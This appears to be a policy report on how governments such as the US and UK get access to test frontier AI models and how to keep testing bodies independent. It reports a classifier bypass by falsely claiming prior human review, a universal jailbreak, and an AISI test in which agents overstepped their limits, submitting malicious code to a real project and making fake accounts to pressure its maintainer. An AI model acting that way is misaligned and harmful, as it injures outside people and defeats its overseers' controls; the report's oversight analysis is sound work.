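Testing the public product shows what an ordinary customer can get a model to do and how well its safeguards hold up, but it is a poor guide to the underlying model's abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for help with a high-risk hacking task, Anthropic blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A government that ran a hacking test on Fable would therefore sometimes be testing Opus 4.8.

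Suppose the safeguards block a share *b* of the tasks, and the blocked tasks are no harder than the rest. The tester sees a success rate of

(1 − b)p + bq

where *p* is the newer model's true success rate and *q* is the older model's. If these are 90 and 50 percent, and the safeguards block 60 percent of the tasks, the tester sees 66 percent. The figures are illustrative, but a minister who relied on that 66 percent would badly underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

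When testers get access to a model before its release, their findings can still change the safeguards it launches with, as Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), for example, describes how CAISI and AISI attacked early versions of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous material. Testers got past one version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic redesigned the whole system instead of fixing the single flaw.

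Testing a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With the safeguards on, a model might have refused to try, and AISI could have mistaken refusal for lack of skill.

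That test had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. It also didn't measure how far a criminal would get with the ordinary product, because AISI had switched off the safeguards. A tester who wants to know both that and what the model can do without safeguards needs access to both versions.

Internal records include a company's test results, the design of its safeguards, its incident logs and figures on how its staff use AI. They can show whether a company noticed a danger and whether its public claims are accurate, which a tester can't learn by questioning the model. METR needed this kind of data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Records can also improve ordinary testing. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores in real time, so they could see how close each failed attack came to working.

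### Buying access, agreeing it or requiring it

A government can get access as a customer, by voluntary agreement or by law, and these give it different things.

| | Public product | Unreleased model | Reduced safeguards | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Yes | No | Sometimes, through a company's vetting scheme | No |
| Voluntary agreement | Yes | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Whatever the company chooses to show |
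| Legal power under the EU AI Act | Yes | Disputed | Probably, for models on the EU market | Yes |

Customers can now get more access to models than they could a few years ago. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Anthropic decides who qualifies, but a government tester it accepted could measure Mythos's abilities fairly well soon after release, without a special agreement.

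Voluntary agreements can reach all four levels, and under them the company's engineers will explain odd results. However, the company can end these agreements, and in practice so can its government. Legal powers are much harder for a company to escape, but they apply only to what the law covers and only within its territory.

### The American and British agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the arrangements work:

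- CAISI can test models before release and keep assessing them afterwards.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part.
- Companies receive information they can use to improve their products, but any improvements are voluntary.

The classified settings matter most for weapons, because an expert from a nuclear laboratory can ask a model secret questions there without showing them to the company that built it. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no penalty for a company that pulls out.

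AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is also voluntary. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic supplied versions of its systems ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. It also gave them lists of known weaknesses and of the requests its systems were meant to refuse. The two sides were in touch daily at critical times.

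Companies have good reasons to give governments access. They get free work from specialists in hacking and intelligence, some of whom they could not easily hire, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the product. A new institute that can't yet find weaknesses the company has missed has much less to offer.

### Washington goes first

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the US government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The government gets up to 30 days with such a model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing the partners. The preview is voluntary, and lobbying had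 reportedly cut it from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that officials were worried adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Anthropic suspended the models for everybody because it could not easily tell foreign nationals from Americans.

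The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Anthropic said it could give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The controls ended because Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to an ITPro article linked from the site's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

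In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test AI as ordinary customers. Companies have little reason to turn customers away, but a company's government can make it refuse everyone abroad, so even paid access is less reliable than it looked then.

Nationality affects access in more than one way under these rules. The June directive applied to individuals, so read literally, it would have let the American who leads AISI's safeguard testing keep using Fable 5 while British colleagues could not. The preview applies to governments, so a British tester may have to wait until American officials have finished, however good the tester's security is. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration declined to publish its AI security framework and that groups from the left and right wrote to ask for its release.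 Without the framework, an institute abroad can't easily predict how long a review will take or what might delay it.

AISI had access to both models before the June restriction. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that delegates from national institutes at a meeting in Seoul had asked for earlier information from the US government before it took similar action again.

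### The Mythos 5.1 case

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. The American organisation METR did test the model, and its findings appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

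AISI still had some access to the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use on the same day, and the two have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AISI could test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it lost the chance to examine the model before launch and to measure its hacking and biology skills without the public safeguards.

Anthropic gave no public explanation. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. This is consistent with a government restriction, but Anthropic didn't say that such a restriction had kept the model from AISI.

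A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

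The official's account is hard to reconcile with some of what happened. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, around the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. It had also been able to test Mythos 5 while that model was restricted to selected US organisations. American officials may have finished reviewing those models sooner, or the policy may have been newer and less consistent than the official suggested.

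Another possible reason is that Anthropic paused some external hacking tests, as Ticong reported, which could have affected AISI. The pause followed hacking tests at AISI in July, in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards.

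The White House request is the better explanation because it explains why American organisations got a model that AISI did not. But Politico published its report more than three weeks after the launch, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. The incident may also have contributed. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, but this describes the pattern more than it identifies a separate cause.

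Britain responded mildly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and pointed to its test of GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The White House request came at an awkward time for the prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that officials played down the request's effect. Because the British government depends on goodwill, it had little to gain from a public quarrel with the company or the White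 House.

AISI got its access back with the next version. It tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November, ten weeks after the Mythos 5.1 launch. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI was also still letting it test models without safeguards. It is unclear whether AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish with either model.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That looks too pessimistic after November, though he was right that AISI's access now depends partly on Washington. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation has no enforcement power and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could have made access to the unprotected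 model a condition of selling Fable 5.1 in Britain. But if the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share the unprotected model, the company might have withdrawn Fable from Britain, leaving British businesses without the product and AISI still without access.

### Access under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, access depends on where a company sells its model. An American developer has the same duties in the EU market as a French one, and a published law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand documents and evaluate models. RUSI contrasts this with the American preview, which relies on a threshold that outsiders can't see.

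Even so, Mythos 5.1 would be a difficult case. Anthropic could argue that it never put the model on the EU market, because it offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The AI Office could reply that Fable 5.1 is the same model and was on sale. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The talks were about voluntary access, because ENISA doesn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

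The Commission's October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from test environments were requests for internal records. The companies' best defence may be that the tests were research. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it never intended a real-world test because its agents were supposed to be in a closed simulation. The Commission can reply that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches a stranger's computer, whatever the company intended. The Commission would also have a stronger case if the model was already on the market.

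If the companies' interpretation prevails, the AI Office will have to ask for voluntary access to unreleased models, and RUSI found that developers are reluctant to grant it because the Office is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't help much, because it asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term.

### How the tester's home changes its access

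The need for security clearance favours a body inside or close to a security agency. Cleared staff can use secret test questions, and developers can be more confident that a model won't leak. AISI gets some of these benefits by working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the design of Zero Energy. A university-based hub would find them harder to get. It would also struggle to meet nationality conditions, because a single laboratory may employ researchers from a dozen countries.

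Trust favours a body that can't fine the company, though it wasn't enough to get AISI the unreleased Mythos 5.1.

The government as a whole holds most of the bargaining power. The US can block exports, and the EU can threaten to close a large market. A testing body benefits from that power only if someone senior will raise its case, which is a good reason to place it near the head of government. AISI is in the Cabinet Office, and Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September. Outsiders can't tell whether that meeting helped restore access.

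Moving the monitoring body to another ministry won't change where the developers are. The leading American companies answer to the US government first, so a country without a frontier developer of its own should plan for long periods without early access. It can still test released products and downloadable models, and no foreign official can cut off its access to a model it has already downloaded.

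### What an access agreement should contain

An agreement can't force a company to keep cooperating, but it can settle many disputes in advance and make it obvious when cooperation has stopped. It should cover at least these points:

- **Versions.** The tester should get the model with and without safeguards, and test it again after any large change. METR tested an early version of the Mythos 5.2 model that was better at AI research than the released one, as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted. With Mythos Preview the change went the other way, because partners received the later version that did better in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.
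- **Time.** GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester given only a weekend could barely finish one round. Thirty days, the most that the US government asks for, would be a reasonable request.
- **Records.** The company should supply its own test results, the design of its safeguards and live classifier scores, and name an engineer who can answer questions.
- **People.** The agreement should specify which staff, contractors and foreign governments can see the material, and any rules on citizenship or clearance.
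- **Containment and incidents.** It should make one side responsible for checking that a test environment is closed and for watching the runs. It should also set a deadline for reporting an escape, and say how testing restarts after a pause.
- **Publication.** The company should have a fixed period to correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, with no veto over the conclusions.
- **Withdrawal.** A company that withholds a model should give notice and reasons in writing, including whether a government asked it to. If the law stops it from explaining, it should at least confirm that it is withholding the model. The tester should keep its earlier results whatever happens.

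## Linking findings to decisions while protecting independence

Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a government could build a good measurement body but never connect it to decision-makers. The body might publish careful charts for years while ministers relied on what companies told them. This risk was one reason Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the work in-house. They predicted that if governments didn't build this capacity, AI products would keep surprising them and legislators would respond with hurried, imprecise laws.

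The opposite danger is that a body becomes so close to political leaders that they control its findings, or at least what others hear about them. A president who can phone the head of a testing team can also sack that person, hold back a report, or keep asking for new drafts until unwelcome findings are removed. Accepting some interference may not bring influence in return, since CAISI seems to have faced interference in 2026 without having much influence.

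### What happened at CAISI in 2026

Much of what outsiders know about CAISI's year comes from unnamed sources in news reports. The table separates those sources' claims from claims that anyone can check or that several outlets state as fact.

| Month | Public record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new director left within days | The White House's feud with Anthropic was part of the reason |
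| May | An announcement of agreements with three companies disappeared from the Commerce Department's website | White House officials ordered its removal |
| June | Congress asked in August why CAISI's reports had stopped | White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing |
| June | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models | CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision |
| October | President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new AI task force | – |
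| October | – | CAISI's leaders would report to White House offices |

The director who left in April was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job. A Wall Street Journal story, republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House asked him to resign, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that he was fired. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. It is reasonable to worry about putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing its models, but the White House could have raised that concern before hiring him. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

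The announcement that disappeared in May described CAISI's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department did not explain why it disappeared. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials wanted it taken down while they finished the executive order on model testing that President Trump signed in June.

After the president signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The reported halt was temporary, at least in form, and it wasn't complete, because CAISI's assessments of two Chinese models came out in July. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together.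 A national security memo that the White House released at about the same time lends the report some support, because its section on AI threats names security officials and leaves out CAISI.

The restriction on Anthropic's models also came in June. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Transformer found that CAISI was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI's results could have reached the seven officials by another route, since one of them was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. But nobody has described those results changing anyone's mind.

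CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) dates the new task force to 4 October. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that it has four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is in charge, and the others run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the group should produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. CAISI may well contribute to that report, but it is not represented among the people who will sign it.

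Eight days later, The Information reported the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA also relays a senior Commerce official's account that Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to one White House office. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement was and how many offices were involved. But the basic claim is probably true, because one account came from a White House official who defended the move and the other from former officials with no obvious reason to help the White House.

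### Whether it helps to be closer

Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House would politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, and that officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that the choice of leaders for the new task force treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

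The evidence supports part of Toh's argument. CAISI's reports did stop, and the public got no proper explanation. But nobody has shown that an official changed a CAISI finding, and withholding a result is a different offence from falsifying one. The events of June also don't fit well with the idea that officials were protecting the industry. The Hindustan Times reported that the people behind the halt wanted security to count for more in judging models, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. That looks more like a fight over who controls model testing. The task force's leadership also complicates Toh's argument, because one of its four leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which does consumer protection.

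Defenders of the move say it could bring CAISI better coordination, more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. This argument is reasonable, because the June decision came out of a contest among senior officials, many of them in the White House, and a testing team two levels down in another department was badly placed to affect it.

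However, CAISI seems to have been fairly close to the White House already. If Kratsios and Cairncross had been co-managing it since April, it had two patrons there during the weeks when its tests had so little influence. A defender of moving its leaders there could reply that two busy officials with other jobs are no substitute for full-time leaders, and Transformer reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for models. CAISI hasn't received more money either and still gets $10 million a year. Moving three leaders without the laboratory is also a practical risk, because after a year in the White House they may no longer know what the latest tests show.

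### AISI, the prime minister and Parliament

Britain has put its testers closer to the head of government than the US had before October, and so far there has been no public quarrel over a finding. For about a year, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

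This arrangement created a very short route from a test to a decision. Leung, who had helped build AISI's research programme, could explain a result directly to the prime minister before several layers of officials had softened it. But a prime minister also needs an adviser who can say that AISI is exaggerating a risk or asking for too much money, and Leung would have been judging her own organisation. Her two new jobs create a milder version of the same problem. The earlier arrangement also depended heavily on one person. When Leung stepped back, the government promised only to appoint a new adviser "in due course".

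The best example of AISI's access to the top is the four-page letter that its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. It concerns how far AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and it draws on three years of AISI's own research as well as data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the American business magazine Inc., gives the main figures:

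- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of research tasks in August, under human supervision. In February the share was below 1 percent.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much at list prices as it paid its researchers, leaving out their shares.

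Neither company was yet developing new models without people. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Governments may also learn about these developments late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

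The letter's central judgement was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it described this judgement as "highly uncertain". It found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also listed things that could slow progress, such as shortages of computing power and training data, and acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates. That last caveat is important because a company's estimate about itself sounds more official when a government body sends it to the prime minister.

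Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. He read out the part about being highly uncertain, an improvement on April, when ministers cited AISI's Mythos test but left out its main limitation. He asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. On the same day, AISI published a longer public explanation, *Technical primer*, which covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments keep track.

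The letter is close to the best link one could expect between findings and a leader. It is less clear whether it changed a decision, because a Cabinet committee and an international campaign both take longer than a day to plan. It probably gave Burnham firmer grounds for things he already meant to do. It also became public because he wanted it to, and it suited his plan to seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries. A different leader might have set it aside without publishing it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

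Burnham's interest was also quite new. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By November Burnham was warning MPs about a dangerous tipping point. AISI had test results ready when his interest grew, which is a good argument for funding such a body through the years when nobody senior is paying attention.

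Parliament has had more trouble dealing with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI didn't confirm the request until September, and then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI had no legal duty to attend. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle had promised in 2025 to keep both Houses updated on AISI's work, but by the following summer he had left his post and his department no longer existed.

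The prime minister could use AISI's findings within a day, while a committee waited almost two months for a meeting. A body that depends on the head of government for its money and its place in Whitehall will tend to put the head of government's needs before the legislature's, unless a law entitles the legislature to some of the body's time.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 because members were voting on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear power with little technical advice from outside the executive branch. The office began work in 1974 and produced around 750 reports before it closed, on topics ranging from acid rain to genetic engineering.

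The US Office of Technology Assessment was designed to be independent. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it and appointed its director for six years. The president could not dismiss the director or edit reports. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior member of the other party. The reports usually set out several policy options without recommending one, so a committee could use the analysis without accepting someone else's conclusion.

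Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, including what Congress spent on itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the budget, but closing an entire agency would symbolise the promised cuts. Critics also complained that its big studies often took more than a year and could arrive after the vote, and that other bodies did similar work. Some conservatives had distrusted it since the 1980s, when its reports cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried and failed to save the office, which closed at the end of September 1995.

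Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the 1972 law. The office kept its legal existence, its duties and its balanced board, but had no staff. Later attempts to revive it failed, though Congress had its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, take up technology assessments.

The law protected the office from presidents for two decades, but not from Congress, the only body it served. The office worked mainly for committee chairs, and after 40 years of Democratic control of the House, many of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had got little use out of it. Slow reports made this worse. A body with formal ties to decision-makers can still lose their support if its answers arrive after the decisions or reach only a few of the people who vote on its budget.

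### A law, a fixed term and secure money

Transformer argued that putting CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence. If its tasks were in statute, a Commerce Secretary could not rewrite them alone, as Lutnick did in 2025. But a statute would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because officials can replace a director, take down a web page and ask staff to report to someone new without changing the law that created the body.

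A law helps more if it has clauses aimed at those moves. Under the bill that the House Science Committee approved in June, CAISI's director would decide whether to publish evaluations, so an instruction from the National Cyber Director to stop would have had no legal force. A clause naming the one official who can direct CAISI would have made the October arrangement plainly unlawful unless the law was openly amended. Still, a director who had seen Burns last only four days in the job might have done as the White House asked anyway, so the power to publish isn't worth much unless the director also has some protection.

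A fixed term is the usual protection for an agency head, but it is weak if the law does not also limit the grounds for dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term set by law, but the law does not limit the president's reasons for removal. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours of a poor jobs report. To be useful, a fixed term for the head of a monitoring body would therefore need to come with a short list of grounds for dismissal, such as misconduct or incapacity, and a duty to give the legislature the reasons in writing.

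In the US, even that protection might not hold. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that Congress could not shield that agency's single director from dismissal by the president. CAISI's director is far more junior and regulates nobody, so a court might treat the post differently. If such a rule had been in place in April, the White House would have had to accuse Burns of some failing, keep him, or risk a lawsuit. It might also have checked his background more carefully before appointing him, which would have been better for everyone. The drawback of a fixed term is that a government may be stuck with a weak director for five or six years, which is a long time in AI.

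Multi-year funding would not have changed any of the events of 2026, because there is no sign that anyone used CAISI's budget to put pressure on it. But it would have weakened one argument for moving closer to the White House, since a body that has to seek funding every year has a reason to please whoever might provide it. The Office of Technology Assessment is the clearer case, because a single annual spending bill was enough to close it. Multi-year funding would have given it more time, perhaps enough to win over some of the new majority in Congress. A determined majority could still have cancelled the money, but it would have had to do so openly instead of leaving a line out of the next budget.

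### Publishing by default

The most useful safeguard in June would have been a rule that the body publishes its assessments unless someone can justify withholding them. Statistical offices already work much like this. They announce the date of each release well in advance, so people notice if the unemployment figures don't appear. CAISI had no such calendar, and Congress didn't start asking where the reports were until August.

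A workable rule for model testing might go like this:

1. The body publishes each assessment within 30 days of finishing the test or of the model's release, whichever is later.
2. An official who wants to hold something back identifies the passage and states the harm in writing.
3. The only acceptable grounds are that the passage would help an attacker, reveal secret test questions or disclose a company's trade secrets.
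4. The hold ends after 90 days unless the official renews it.
5. If the whole assessment has to stay secret, the body still publishes the name of the model, the date of the test and the ground for secrecy.

The order in June reportedly covered CAISI's model assessments regardless of their content, so it could not have met the second condition. The White House could have broken the rule, but doing so would have left a visible gap where a report should have been. With two July reports on Chinese models and none on American ones, readers couldn't tell whether the difference reflected security, company secrets or politics. A list of withheld assessments, with the ground for withholding each, would have shown the reason. It would have helped long before 2026, because most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were already unpublished when the halt began.

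Security officials have a serious objection to this. Criminals can learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. AISI's assessment of Mythos Preview gave success rates and the number of steps completed without explaining how to carry out the attacks, which suggests that careful writing can deal with most of the problem. Delaying publication by some weeks would be easy to defend when the ability is newly discovered and anyone can download the model.

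Companies may also object to publication, and the body can't ignore them while its access to their models is voluntary. A developer that expects publication might withhold its next unreleased model. Publishing only after the model is on sale, and giving the developer time to correct errors first, would address much of this concern. But a frontier developer gains less from a published score than a face recognition company does, so a government should expect to lose some cooperation. Publishing the results of regular tests is probably worth that loss, and the body could still agree to stricter secrecy for exploratory work with a company.

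### Reports to the legislature, and a right to a reply

Some findings have to stay secret, and the legislature is the natural check on those. Every quarter, a body could send a committee a list of the tests it has completed, including unpublished ones, with a classified annex for members cleared to read it. In the US case, Congress would have known by the summer which assessments existed and who had held them up. In the British case, if there had been two fixed hearings a year, Byrne would not have needed to write his letter, and MPs could have questioned AISI about its evidence directly instead of hearing it from the prime minister.

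Legislators don't always want to know. In 2026 the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, and a committee chair can receive an alarming list and do nothing. The duty is still useful because the list goes to members of both parties, and those in opposition have good reason to read it. Staff also find it easier to resist an improper instruction when they know they will have to account for it in a few weeks.

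These safeguards protect a body from interference, but they don't require anyone to consider its findings, which was CAISI's other problem in June. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the US, sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary can refuse any part of the recommendation but must give reasons. This duty applies wherever the board is housed, so the board doesn't need to be close to the secretary's office.

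For frontier models, 90 days is much too long. A rule for CAISI might instead require any department that restricts or clears a model to record, within a week, what CAISI's tests found and how far the decision relied on them. Under such a rule, the officials who argued over Anthropic's models could still have settled the matter among themselves, but someone would have had to read the test results to write the record.

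## Choosing an arrangement for a particular government

Whittlestone and Clark left the choice of arrangement open because it depends so heavily on the institutions a country already has. That is still true, but a government can work through the choice in a fixed order:

1. Decide what role the body will play.
2. Note which conditions in the country help or hinder each arrangement, and drop any that can't work there.
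3. Score the arrangements that remain.
4. Try the best one for a year, after writing down what would count as success.

### What the body is for

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, described four roles that a public institution for AI could play:

- A coordinator helps other bodies fit their work together and avoid duplication.
- An analyser gathers information and draws conclusions from it.
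- A developer (of policy, not of AI) turns conclusions into proposals that a government can adopt.
- An investigator checks whether companies or public bodies are obeying the rules.

Monitoring is mostly an analyser's work. The hub of a network is also a coordinator, and the AI Office is an investigator that can impose fines, a power Stix left for others to study. Stix expected real institutions to mix these roles, and thought an analyser with deep expertise in one subject might usefully become a policy developer. The risk is that a team that has proposed a rule has a reason to find evidence for it. A government should therefore choose one main role and be slow to add others.

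Stix also pointed out that whoever asks for an analysis can shape the result by how they frame the question, even if they supply the analyser with none of the data. For example, a security minister who asks only about hacking will learn only about hacking. It is still worth finding a named user for every measurement, but the team should keep some time for questions that nobody has asked.

Whatever its role, the body needs what Stix called technical and human capacity. Technical capacity means computing power, data and places to run tests. If a government has none of its own, companies can become its only source of information about what the technology can do. Human capacity can come from staff or outside experts, but Stix doubted that a body could rely on outsiders alone, because someone inside has to know what to ask them. Even the smallest hub therefore needs a few people who can run a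 test.

In countries where AI companies hire their own auditors, the government should also decide what its testers will add to the auditors' work. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn raised this with the Associated Press in November 2026, asking what role government testing plays if companies also test themselves or pay others to do it. A reasonable answer is that government testers can use secret questions and recheck a sample of the auditors' results.

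### Conditions in the country

| Condition | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that already tests technical products | A team in that agency | It has methods, contracts and some of the companies' trust |
| Rigid civil service pay | A network, or a separate agency with its own pay scale | Universities set their own salaries, and a law can free an agency from the ministry's |
| Flexible pay and hiring | A new unit | It can recruit specialists within months |
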